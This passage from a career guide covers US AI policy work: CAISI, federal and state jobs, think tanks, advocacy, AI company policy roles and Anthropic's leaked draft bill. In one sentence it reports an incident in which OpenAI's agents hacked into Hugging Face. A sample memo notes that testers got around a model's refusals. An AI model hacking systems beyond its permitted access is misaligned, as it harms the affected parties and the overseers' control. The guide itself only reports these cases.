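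The White House has meanwhile taken more control of CAISI. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to the news site The Information, whose White House source blamed poor coordination with Commerce.

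Critics of the move fear that officials will alter or bury findings that embarrass AI companies. Its defenders expect CAISI to gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could be right. Kratsios can act on a worrying test result faster than a NIST manager can, but outsiders can't check how officials respond to unpublished results. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Some related work still comes out through partners. In October, Scale AI released a chemistry-risk benchmark it had made with CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

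### Appointees and civil servants

Federal jobs differ in who does the hiring and how long people stay. The president's administration chooses political appointees, who usually leave when it does. Civil servants are career employees who are formally nonpartisan and stay on under the next president. The Senior Executive Service (SES) consists of the senior managers just below the appointees, and most of them are civil servants. The numbers below are from 80,000 Hours' 2019 article.

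| | Political appointees | Senior Executive Service |
|---|---|---|
| Number | About 4,000 | About 7,000 |
| Power | Set direction and priorities | Turn priorities into programmes, advise appointees |
| Tenure | At most until the administration ends, often much less | Usually across administrations |
| Usual route in | Party ties plus a career in industry, academia, think tanks or the military | Promotion within government |

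80,000 Hours thinks appointees usually have more influence. But almost all of them need ties to the president's party, and serving one party can rule a person out of jobs under the other. Credentials also help a lot. Under Biden, 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff had Ivy League degrees.

Civil servants can have any politics, but they have to carry out the president's policies. The "Super Intelligence" order is a mild case. Some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026), but a State Department official told diplomats to use it in all their documents and remarks. A civil servant who thinks a chip export rule is dangerously weak may have to help write it anyway. Staying in the job gives that person a chance to fix the details, and possibly to help write a better rule later.

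### Is a junior civil service job a bad start?

80,000 Hours generally advises against starting an AI policy career in a low-level civil service job, because reaching a senior one usually takes a long time. It suggests gaining experience elsewhere first. A law degree or a relevant master's degree lets people enter the civil service at a higher level, and someone who does well in a think tank may be able to skip many of the lower levels.

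The odds of promotion support this advice, perhaps more strongly than the charity realised. Its 2019 article estimated that an average federal employee in Washington would spend 6% of their career in the SES. But the article's own figures of about 7,000 SES posts and 370,000 federal employees in Washington suggest about 2%, or less than a year of a 40-year career. Graduates of top law and policy schools probably have better odds, though the article's only evidence for this is conventional wisdom in Washington.

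The case against the advice is that specialists can have influence without seniority, because senior officials rely so heavily on them. A young machine learning specialist at CAISI tests models for dangerous capabilities from the first week. If that specialist designs a test badly, the director may have no way of noticing.

Career staff also provide continuity. CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026, including an acting head, and each needed staff who knew what earlier evaluations had found and which companies had cooperated. An appointee with a good idea and 18 months to carry it out depends on such staff. But CAISI has lost staff too, so civil service status doesn't guarantee that the knowledge stays.

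If most of the important decisions about AI come within the next three to five years, someone who starts at the bottom of a large department now will probably still be junior when they are made. That is a good reason not to take a general administrative job in the hope of promotion, but a much weaker reason to turn down a technical job at CAISI or the Bureau of Industry and Security, where the work itself bears on AI risk.

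### Federal employment since January 2025

Civil service jobs have become fewer and less secure under Trump. Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, said in November 2025 that about 317,000 employees would leave that year and about 68,000 would join, a net loss of roughly a tenth of the workforce. Many left through a scheme that paid them for several months after they stopped working, and agencies dismissed many recent hires, who had few job protections.

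Trump also froze most civilian hiring on taking office. In October 2025, a new order replaced the freeze and required agencies to set up committees, including political appointees, to approve new hires. OPM added short essay questions to job applications, one of which asked how applicants would advance the president's orders and priorities. Applicants could reasonably doubt OPM's assurance that agencies would not screen out people who left the essays blank.

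A new job category called Schedule Policy/Career is the change that affects policy careers most directly. Under a rule that OPM finalised in February 2026, the president can move career posts that influence policy into this category, and agencies can then dismiss the people in them without the usual right of appeal. OPM expected it to cover about 50,000 posts, or 2% of the federal workforce. Supporters argue that elected leaders need to be able to remove officials who obstruct them, but civil servants who can lose their jobs for giving unwelcome advice have less reason to give it. The rule also covers the posts that people who want to influence AI policy would most like to have. It therefore weakens the continuity argument for career posts, though less for technical staff than for policy staff.

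The administration has been recruiting technologists while cutting the overall federal workforce. In December 2025 OPM launched the US Tech Force, which aimed to place about 1,000 engineers and other specialists in agencies for two years. The June 2026 order gave OPM 60 days to expand the programme's route for cybersecurity specialists. For a software engineer, the programme could be a much faster way into government than the usual career path. But it serves the whole government, so a recruit might spend the two years modernising a payments system. Finding out which agency and project are on offer before accepting would help a recruit judge whether the work bears on AI risk.

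## What can be done from state governments, think tanks, advocacy groups and AI companies?

State officials can make binding rules on AI without waiting for the federal government. People at think tanks, advocacy groups and AI companies can influence such rules only by persuading those with the power to make them.

### State governments

State jobs look much like federal ones on a smaller scale. Legislative aides draft bills and prepare hearings, a governor's advisers negotiate changes and recommend whether to sign, and agency staff carry out the law.

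80,000 Hours thinks states often move much faster than Congress. A single party dominates many state legislatures, so fewer people can block a bill. State staffs also tend to be smaller and know less about technology, so one capable hire can have a large influence. If a state senator has one aide for all technology issues, that aide may be the only person in the office who can tell whether a company's objection to a bill describes a real engineering problem. The same conditions can also speed up bad bills, since a small staff is less likely to catch mistakes.

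A rule in a big state can also affect the whole country. When California makes a company publish its plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, as SB 53 does, people in every state can read the plan. The company also has little reason to use different safety procedures for a model it sells everywhere. Carmakers responded similarly to California's strict emissions standards from the 1960s, and this is now called the California effect. The effect is probably strong for rules on how companies develop, test and document models, including New York's RAISE Act, but probably weak for rules on how a state's schools use chatbots, because a company can easily follow those in one state only.

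Other governments also copy state laws. Massachusetts pioneered vaccination mandates, and Florida pioneered computer crime laws. In 2026 Anthropic drafted a federal bill with risk thresholds taken directly from California law. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, said so in a reply to critics quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

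80,000 Hours guesses that California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington are the most important states for AI. Within them, it favors the legislature, the governor's office and the agencies that carry out AI laws. Their relative influence changes as a bill advances. Legislative staff write most of the text, but the governor's staff can demand late changes by hinting at a veto. Once the bill is law, an agency may decide how detailed a company's incident reports must be and whether anyone follows them up.

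California's and New York's legislatures meet all year and have permanent staff. Texas does most of its lawmaking in five months every two years, and some legislative jobs there end with the session. State jobs are generally easier to get than federal ones and bring responsibility sooner. The skills transfer well to federal work in Washington, though contacts made in a state job may be less useful there.

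The main limit on state work is federal preemption. Federal law usually overrides state law when the two conflict. Where Congress has constitutional authority, as it does over interstate commerce, it can also bar states from legislating on a whole subject. The Senate voted 99–1 against one proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025, but proposals to preempt state laws keep returning. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes two federal proposals that would override frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois while sparing child safety laws. They are Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026.

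Work on state laws can still be useful if Congress later preempts them. According to Cimino, some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI law that doesn't constrain regulation. State laws therefore give supporters of regulation something to trade for a strong federal standard. But a weak federal law that preempted state laws could be worse than no federal law.

### Think tanks

Think tanks do the research that officials have no time for. A researcher might spend three months on how to check whether a foreign data centre is training a banned model, then condense the answer into two pages for the State Department. Trust and timing matter a lot, because an aide preparing a senator for a Thursday hearing needs five good questions by Wednesday and will probably ask someone whose earlier answers proved reliable. 80,000 Hours thinks the most effective think tanks build relationships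 like this instead of publishing a 50-page report and hoping it gets read.

Researchers also suggest wording for bills and find faults in other people's wording, which can show committee aides which clauses to fix. Soon after Anthropic's draft leaked, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) pointed out that the independent evaluators who would assess AI companies under the bill could certify themselves. Bullock expected this to make them compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

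Think tanks supply government with staff as well as ideas. A new president has thousands of political posts to fill and often recruits from think tanks that share the administration's views. A junior researcher sometimes follows a senior colleague into government. Dean Ball's move from outside writer to White House drafter shows how quickly someone outside government can gain influence. But this route opens mainly when a party aligned with the think tank wins. Someone who joins the left-leaning Center for American Progress or the right-leaning Heritage Foundation in the hope of an executive branch job is partly betting on the result of the 2028 election.

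#### AI groups and general think tanks

Some think tanks, such as RAND, cover many subjects. RAND is a large nonpartisan research organisation that began as a US Air Force project in the 1940s. It does much of its work under federal contract and has published research on liability for AI harms. Defence officials know RAND even when they have never heard of a small AI group. Its staff can move to another subject if AI policy doesn't suit them. But clients who pay for research have a large say in what it covers.

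Specialist groups can spend all their time on advanced AI. LawAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) produce policy research and train people for the field, though 80,000 Hours notes that they aren't traditional Washington think tanks. METR and Epoch AI do more technical work. METR evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are, and Epoch AI tracks and forecasts AI progress. METR investigated the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face. A generalist organisation would probably have struggled to do this within weeks.

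Some AI policy credentials carry weight among technology specialists but less in the rest of Washington. A graduate who is unsure about AI might therefore gain more from a general think tank than from a specialist group, which might better suit a machine learning engineer or a lawyer with a specific AI project. 80,000 Hours takes a similar view of early careers. It stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs unrelated to transformative AI but kept junior ones because they build career capital (*Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board*, 2026).

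#### Why most think tank work changes little

Think tanks can't pass, sign or enforce laws. Andrew Selee, who helped run one as executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, wrote that if we judge think tanks by whether they get policy implemented, "most would probably fail most of the time." This test leaves out the harmful proposals that think tanks helped to stop, but those are even harder to count.

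80,000 Hours calls the impact of think tanks "lumpy", meaning occasionally very high but hard to predict. It tells people starting out to expect more benefit from career capital than from direct influence. Congress may be better even for career capital, since three years as a congressional staffer often signals more practical knowledge than three years at a think tank.

### Advocacy groups

Advocacy groups usually want a particular outcome and spend more of their time pushing for it. Their lobbyists ask aides to support specific bills or amendments. Organisers get voters to call their senators, and press staff try to keep the issue in the news.

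Much of the work is building coalitions. A senator who has never heard of an AI safety group may still listen if a children's charity, a trade union and a group of local pastors sign the same letter. But each member wants something in return, so a bill on dangerous capabilities can pick up provisions on copyright and chatbots that attract new opponents as well as new supporters.

Election spending influences policy less directly. A group that helps to defeat one opponent of AI regulation may make other opponents more cautious, and a legislator who won with its help will probably take its calls. Super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts, pay for much of the election advertising, but they can't coordinate it with candidates.

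Most think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which lets donors deduct their gifts. These charities can't support or oppose candidates, and can only do a limited amount of lobbying. They can choose to have the limit set by a formula, which allows 20% of the first $500,000 they spend each year and smaller shares of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. Under this formula, a charity that spends $2 million a year could spend $250,000 of it on lobbying. Asking a senator to vote for a bill counts towards the limit, but a balanced study of the bill generally doesn't.

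A 501(c)(4) "social welfare" group can lobby without such a limit and do some election work, but its donors can't deduct their gifts. Many organisations therefore run one of each. An applicant who wants to lobby should ask which of the two is hiring, since the job title may not make it clear.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, has a separate Action Fund that worked on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. 80,000 Hours interviewed Nathan Calvin, then the fund's senior policy counsel, about the bill in August 2024, just after both chambers passed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, which shows that one official can block a bill even after advocates have helped get it through the legislature.

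### Insider persuasion or public pressure?

People who agree about the dangers of AI often disagree about how to get officials and companies to act. Some prefer to work quietly with them, offer text they can use and accept compromises. Cimino defends this approach for Anthropic, which hopes to move the discussion in Congress in "a productive direction" by addressing the concerns of members who want preemption. Hashim says the company's broader theory is to use its lead in AI to be included in policy discussions in Washington. Much of 80,000 Hours' advice on think tanks also relies on earning officials' trust.

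Others think that insiders concede too much to keep their access, and that politicians and companies will act only when ignoring the problem hurts them. Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, and Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, hold this view. Both signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of using its safety reputation for commercial and political gain. CAIS organised the statement and published it on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading.

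The signers ranged from AI safety researchers to Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, said the signers "disagree on almost everything" except the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). Such a broad coalition is good at getting attention but would have trouble agreeing on a bill.

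The statement doesn't seem to have put off investors. By November 24 it had more than 1,000 signatures, while the share sale had raised a record $81 billion or more, according to *AISN #86*, an issue of CAIS's own newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The statement could still influence lawmakers in 2027, though it doesn't ask them for any particular law.

The reaction to Anthropic's leaked draft is better evidence that public pressure works. Politico published the draft on October 16. Critics attacked specific provisions over the weekend, and by October 19 Cimino had called the preemption language "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Nothing suggests that the earlier private discussions would have produced this so quickly. But the criticism was effective partly because people like Bullock and Calvin had the insider's skill of reading legislative text and identifying exactly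 what was wrong with it. And the promise was only to revise a draft, which may not lead to a better law.

An organisation can use both approaches. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, has a chief government affairs officer, Jason Van Beek, who also signed the statement. Using both is harder for one person. A policy researcher who publicly calls a company reckless may find it harder to get information from its staff, and possibly to get a job with a politician who likes the company. But someone who stays quiet for years to protect their access may never find a good moment to use it.

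### Policy jobs at AI companies

Some policy staff at a frontier AI company lobby governments, answer officials' questions and draft legislative proposals. Others help the company's leaders write internal rules, such as which tests a model must pass before release. These rules can matter even when governments do nothing, but the company can usually change them whenever it likes.

#### How the advice from 80,000 Hours changed

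When 80,000 Hours revised *Working in US AI policy* in 2023, it gave five reasons for preferring a policy job at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Intel or OpenAI to a similarly senior one in Washington:

- Leading companies would probably matter more than the US government to AI development in the near term.
- They had fewer senior staff, so each role likely had more impact.
- Moving from a company into government later would probably be fairly easy.
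- Employees would have less need to work on unimportant problems to advance their careers.
- They would learn more about AI than almost anywhere else.

The same article argued that AI policy work inside governments was more neglected than work at the top companies. This counts against the advice, since an extra person may achieve more where fewer people work on the problem.

80,000 Hours became less confident within a year. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) introduced updated advice in which the charity's overall view was "it's complicated". Events since June 2023 had made it more concerned about these jobs, though it still thought some people should take them. The experts it surveyed disagreed a lot, even when they had similar views of the risks. It considered safety research, security and some governance roles much more likely to help than jobs that simply speed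 up AI progress.

The November 2025 guide doesn't list AI companies among its five most promising kinds of policy institution. This isn't a full retraction, since the guide mainly compares parts of government and the groups around them. In 2024 the charity also said it was becoming clearer that policy jobs inside key AI organisations could be critical. The advice has changed from generally preferring companies to judging each role and company individually.

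Some of the 2023 reasons have probably also weakened. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch", so experience there may be of little help to someone who wants to join this administration. Governments are also now writing rules for frontier AI, which makes it less obvious that a policy job inside a company is better than one in Washington.

#### The case for staying out

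Some critics reject these jobs entirely. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises against working at a frontier AI company in every case. It argues that the companies' main product is research that brings dangerous systems closer. The argument is strongest for engineers, who do that research. Policy staff don't train models, but they can help their company avoid rules that would slow it down. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* criticizes 80,000 Hours for advertising jobs at these companies that looked more like lobbying than safety work.

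In the open letter *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urges employees who prioritise safety to leave. He grants that they have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough. He also uses the letter to recruit for LawZero, the nonprofit AI developer he runs. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, doesn't single out Anthropic, but blames competition for pushing every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Benton left to join METR. If Benton is right, choosing a more responsible employer has limited benefit, because the pressure comes from its rivals.

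#### What the leaked bill shows about company influence

Anthropic's draft is a useful test because the company has long presented itself as the one most willing to support tough regulation. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model was about to cause a foreseeable disaster that would kill or badly hurt over 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department.

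To block a model, Commerce would have to convince a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluator's. The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin, by then at the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law.

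Hashim says the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security and the risks of automating AI research. But the draft did not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Because it would also have overridden state laws, only Congress could have tightened the rules, however fast AI changed.

Anthropic first defended the draft. A spokesperson told Politico that it represented "sensible policies" the company had advocated since June. After the backlash, Cimino said that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices and that it didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. Cimino accepted that the risk thresholds might need another look and that the bar for blocking a model shouldn't be so high that nobody ever used the power, but also argued that courts should guard against abuse of that power, and compared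 it with emergency powers over unsafe workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards.

A company in a dispute with the government can reasonably fear abuse without acting in bad faith. But a company protecting its business would be expected to voice the same fear, and an outsider can't easily tell the two motives apart.

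In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had not read the legislative text himself, admitted mistakes in the process and said that the policy team had exceeded its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. Some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting the company's approach.

#### Access against commercial interest

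CAIS makes a broader case against Anthropic, Constantin reports. It accuses the company of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as an advantage. It also says that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills and, in February 2026, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. The last charge matters for anyone who hopes to work on a company's internal rules, because the company can discard years of drafting in one revision.

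There is good evidence that AI companies' warnings about AI are sincere, though some people suspect that companies give them only to win rules that shut out competitors. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) calls this suspicion clearly false. Company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and independent experts share the concern. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. All this is much weaker evidence about the companies' lobbying, because people who sincerely fear AI can still convince themselves that a rule that suits their employer is also the safest one.

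If Amodei's account is right, congressional offices asked Anthropic's policy staff for legislative language, and the staff wrote it without their chief executive reading it. Few think tank researchers get that opportunity, so the 2023 argument about influence still has some force. But the staff's bill protected the company on the question of who could stop its models, and the company began to back away only after outsiders saw the text. Employees do have access to lawmakers, but they may not be able to use it to support a rule that would heavily burden the company. Before accepting such a job, an applicant could ask which such rules the team has supported, and whether it still supported them when they came close to becoming law.

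## What skills and personal circumstances does the work demand?

Published evidence on what AI policy employers want is mostly expert opinion, largely from AI safety organisations. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) reports that leaders of these organisations struggled to find people with policy experience, but thought one to three years of it was plenty. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, but did fewer interviews on governance than on technical work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviewed about three years of such material and found surprisingly little recent public information on governance jobs.

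Chiefs of staff in Congress may want something quite different, but nobody seems to have surveyed them about AI jobs. The closest survey is the Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024), in which 84% of senior congressional staff said it was very important for staff to have adequate knowledge and skills, but only 54% were satisfied with the current level.

### The main skills

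An aide needs enough technical understanding to judge whether a lobbyist's objection is valid. If a lobbyist says that a company can't test a model's hacking skills before release, the aide should know that CAISI and several companies already run such tests, and ask why this model is different. That level of understanding is probably enough for a generalist. 80,000 Hours also thinks that most of these jobs require fluency in the subject but not the skills of a leading researcher. An engineer who sets chip thresholds at the Bureau of Industry and Security needs far more technical knowledge.

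Generalists can learn a lot from short courses, published test results and using the models. Some help is also available later in a career. For example, MIT offered senior congressional staff who work on AI a three-day seminar in spring 2026, with travel and hotel paid, according to a letter filed with the House Ethics Committee (2026).

The main gap that MATS Research's interviewees saw in governance candidates was knowledge of institutions. Many technically strong people didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress's powers differ from the executive branch's. For example, a chip engineer who notices that an export rule misses a new chip might write to a senator and wait months for a reply, while someone who knew the system would call the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the rule. A person with adequate knowledge can say who has the power to adopt a proposal, what they would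 have to do next and who could stop them. Books teach the formal part, but the interviewees thought the rest, such as political timing, takes mentoring or time in a government office, which many policy fellowships provide.

Trust matters because politicians can't check most of what their advisers tell them. Advisers earn it partly by admitting when they don't know something, which can be awkward for scientists in government. 80,000 Hours heard of several who became responsible for issues outside their field because colleagues assumed they knew about anything technical. A good sign that advisers have built enough trust is that people who disagree with them still ask for their advice. They build it mainly by keeping small promises for a long time, although one federal employee told 80,000 Hours that seeming extroverted at a first meeting was also key.

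Negotiators have to know which concessions would ruin a policy. Suppose a bill's sponsor wants companies to report dangerous capabilities within 24 hours, and the companies want 30 days. Accepting 72 hours in return for broader coverage is probably a good trade. Letting each company decide what counts as dangerous would make the requirement almost worthless, even with a 24-hour deadline. MATS Research's interviewees said that the ability to accept partial wins and work with opponents separated successful candidates from equally good analysts who struggled. People learn this mostly by watching experienced negotiators and then handling small disputes themselves.

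Judgement is the hardest skill to test. Suppose a bill covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. The threshold may be sensible now, but better training methods could soon produce dangerous models below it, and Congress might not amend the law for a decade. An adequate adviser would give rough odds of this happening and suggest letting an agency update the threshold. Writing down forecasts and scoring them later is good practice, though it can take years to find out whether a policy forecast was right.

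### Turning a test result into one page

Suppose independent testers publish a 60-page report on a company's new AI model. They gave 40 biology graduates a planning exercise about work with a dangerous virus. Half could use the model and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. A House member's legislative assistant has one page to explain the result before Thursday's hearing, where the company will testify.

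> **Subject:** AI model that helps beginners plan dangerous virus work
>
> **Recommendation:** Cosponsor Rep. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act before Thursday.
>
> **What happened:** Testers gave 40 biology graduates a planning exercise. With the AI model, 11 of 20 produced a workable plan. With only the internet, 4 of 20 did. The company had seen similar results before release and told nobody in government.
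>
> **Why it matters:** Lack of expertise stops many people who might try to make a biological weapon. No federal law requires companies to report results like this.
>
> **How sure we are:** The model probably helps with planning. The test was small and involved no lab work, so we don't know if the model would help someone make a virus. Testers used a version without safeguards. The public version usually refuses, but testers got around its refusals in two days.
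>
> **What the company will say:** Reporting could expose weaknesses before the company fixes them. Confidential reports would mostly solve this.
>
> **Question for Thursday:** "When did you first see this result, and whom did you tell?"

The recommendation comes first because the member may read nothing else. The assistant kept the internet-only group, since 11 out of 20 would mean little without it. The assistant also kept the point about safeguards, although it weakens the case, because the company will certainly raise it, and a member who hears it first from a hostile witness may stop trusting the assistant.

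The assistant cut the scoring method, the model's results on a dozen other tests and the statistics. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 20, but this reader only needs to know that the test was small. The assistant also had to cut the details of where the model helped most, because they wouldn't help the member decide anything and could help somebody make a weapon.

The memo contains two requests that the member can act on this week. The report's recommendation, a federal licensing system, might be better policy, but one member can't deliver it in that time. A researcher at a think tank could send almost the same page, but might leave out the request to cosponsor because it would count towards a charity's lobbying limit.

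A memo is good enough if the reader can repeat its main point correctly after one reading. People usually learn to write this way by drafting for an editor who cuts a lot. Barnes's respondents also strongly recommended publishing work, because employers can then see what an applicant can do.

### Which skills matter where

The table is a judgement based on what the jobs involve, since the hiring surveys don't compare institutions.

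| Setting | Skills that matter most | A task that needs them |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Short writing, breadth, negotiation | Brief a member on three unrelated bills in ten minutes |
| Executive branch | Procedure, precision, patience | Get five agencies to agree on one definition |
| Research | Technical or legal depth, judgement | Work out whether inspectors could detect a secret training run |
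| Advocacy | Trust, negotiation, timing | Keep a coalition together after an amendment that half of it dislikes |

Some people are much more useful in one setting than another. A researcher who wants a month to think about each question could be excellent at a think tank and miserable in a House office. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, unpublished data suggest high demand for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that employers most wanted people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. A few impressive projects could show these qualities as well as years of experience.

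### How much degrees help

People in Washington often have to judge strangers quickly, and 80,000 Hours thinks they rely on conventional credentials more than people in other industries do. POLITICO's *Biden stocks his White House with Ivy Leaguers* (2021) found that 41% of Biden's mid-level and senior White House staff had Ivy League degrees, compared with 21% in Trump's first term. The shares with graduate degrees were 78% under Biden and 57% under Trump. Deseret News (2025) counted eight of 23 members of Trump's second-term Cabinet (35%) with degrees from elite institutions, compared with 52% to 60% in previous administrations.

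An elite degree therefore seems to matter less under Trump, though Cabinet members and White House staff aren't directly comparable. The figures also can't show how much the degrees themselves helped. Graduates of these universities may have had better contacts to begin with, and nobody counted the Ivy League graduates who applied and failed.

A law degree is essential for counsel jobs and useful for anyone who drafts bills. A policy master's is shorter and covers more of what a generalist does. Technical degrees and work in the AI industry both show that a person understands AI, and 80,000 Hours thinks industry work is often more valuable than a generic policy background. Doctorates help most with research and senior technical posts. In 2023, 80,000 Hours advised people who could get into a top-ten computer science doctorate to consider technical safety research instead of policy, but it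 also thought someone with both sets of skills could be very valuable in government.

The time they take is a strong argument against long degrees. Someone who starts a three-year law degree in autumn 2027 will finish in 2030, and a doctorate would probably take until 2032 or later. If the most important decisions about AI come before then, a machine learning engineer would do better to spend a year in a government office. A 20-year-old with no experience has less to lose by studying. Credentials also matter less to employers who already know an applicant's work. MATS Research found that AI safety organisations learned more from a trusted colleague's reference than from degrees, interviews or even publications.

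### Citizenship

Foreign nationals have few routes into federal agencies. Harvard Law School's guide for international students lists exceptions to the main restriction on hiring them, including green card holders who have applied for citizenship. But agencies strongly prefer citizens, and a noncitizen usually needs a hard-to-find skill. Some congressional offices hire green card holders, and many think tanks are open to noncitizens with permission to work.

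Many foreign nationals could have more influence at home than in the US. Barnes's respondents listed Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understand AI among the hardest people to find. A German AI specialist, for example, might struggle for years to get a minor job in Washington while employers in Brussels were looking for someone like them.

### Security clearances and drug use

Many jobs in defence and intelligence, and some elsewhere in government, require a security clearance, which gives a person access to classified information. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* that only citizens qualify and that an agency must sponsor them for a particular post, so nobody can get a clearance in advance. According to Go Government's *Background Checks and Security Clearances*, the process usually takes under 90 days but can take up to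 a year. Agencies can sometimes grant an interim clearance within weeks.

Current use of illegal drugs generally rules people out. Past use may too, depending on how frequent and recent it was and whether the applicant intends to use drugs again. Living with a partner who uses drugs can also cause trouble. According to Harvard Law School, applicants to the Justice Department may be rejected for admitting even minor use, but lying about it is perjury. The school and the department both recommend honesty.

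Marijuana use can count against a clearance applicant even where state law allows it, which many people don't realize. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved state-licensed medical marijuana from Schedule I, the most restricted category of drugs, to Schedule III. According to Arnold & Porter's *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants?* (2026), this makes no practical difference to clearances, since the guidelines cover drugs on all five schedules. A hearing on moving other marijuana to Schedule III had reached final briefs by November (Angell, *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing*, 2026), but the same guidelines would still apply to it. For jobs that don't involve sensitive information, agencies can't reject someone only for past marijuana use.

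Other common fears are exaggerated. Under the government-wide rules, dual citizens don't have to give up their second passport, though individual agencies can be stricter. Seeing a therapist doesn't harm an application, and hiding a problem can raise more concern than treating it. Applicants do have to list close foreign contacts, which could take a while for someone who has worked in the international AI safety community. 80,000 Hours suggests keeping ten years of records on addresses and foreign travel.

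### Party and donations

80,000 Hours warns that donations, like other ties to a party, can effectively limit a person to that party for many roles. Federal donation records are public, so a hiring manager can find old contributions. A student who gives $250 to a presidential candidate could rule out a White House job eight years later.

Joining a party makes sense for someone who wants to work in Congress, since trying to stay acceptable to both parties may leave them without strong supporters in either. People who don't want to choose a party can apply to the civil service, the Congressional Research Service or a nonpartisan think tank. 80,000 Hours also advises people to consider their allegiances carefully before declaring them.

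### Location, hours and burnout

Most of the federal jobs are in Washington, where staff usually work in an office and often wear a suit. Someone who can't move there could work for a state government, or do research and visit Washington regularly. 80,000 Hours warns that Washington's culture revolves around networking and status, and that having the right ideas isn't always enough to succeed.

People who want quick promotion may work up to 80 hours a week. In the Congressional Management Foundation's survey, 81% of senior staff felt overwhelmed by the demands of their jobs. More than three-quarters were frustrated that they couldn't achieve as much as they wanted. Heated rhetoric also made many consider leaving Congress. Rhetoric from the other party had this effect on 44% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, and rhetoric from their own party on 59% of Republicans but only 16% of Democrats.

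Feeling overwhelmed isn't the same as burnout, but the survey didn't include anyone who had already quit. People who came to Washington because of AI risk may find the work especially frustrating, since they will spend much of their time on other subjects, with colleagues who don't share their priorities. Hours vary a lot between offices, so it is worth asking former staff about them before accepting a job.

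### Are AI tools changing which skills are scarce?

Many policymakers in Washington already use AI for routine research and writing. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, most commonly for background research (42%) and for writing or editing statements, memos and reports (40%). The share who said AI informs their views on a topic rose from 17% in 2025 to 27%, level with experts and web searches. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that congressional staff also use AI to prepare hearing questions and draft amendments.

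Many congressional staff are unsure how to use AI tools well. Wilson (2026), who trains them, told House appropriators that in every session people said they felt behind and didn't know what the rules allowed. The rules also differ by chamber. According to the think tank AEI, the House has approved Claude but the Senate hasn't. The Senate does give each employee a free licence for Gemini or ChatGPT, 404 Media reported. An aide who can use these tools well and catch their mistakes now has an advantage, but it may not last long as the tools improve and training catches up.

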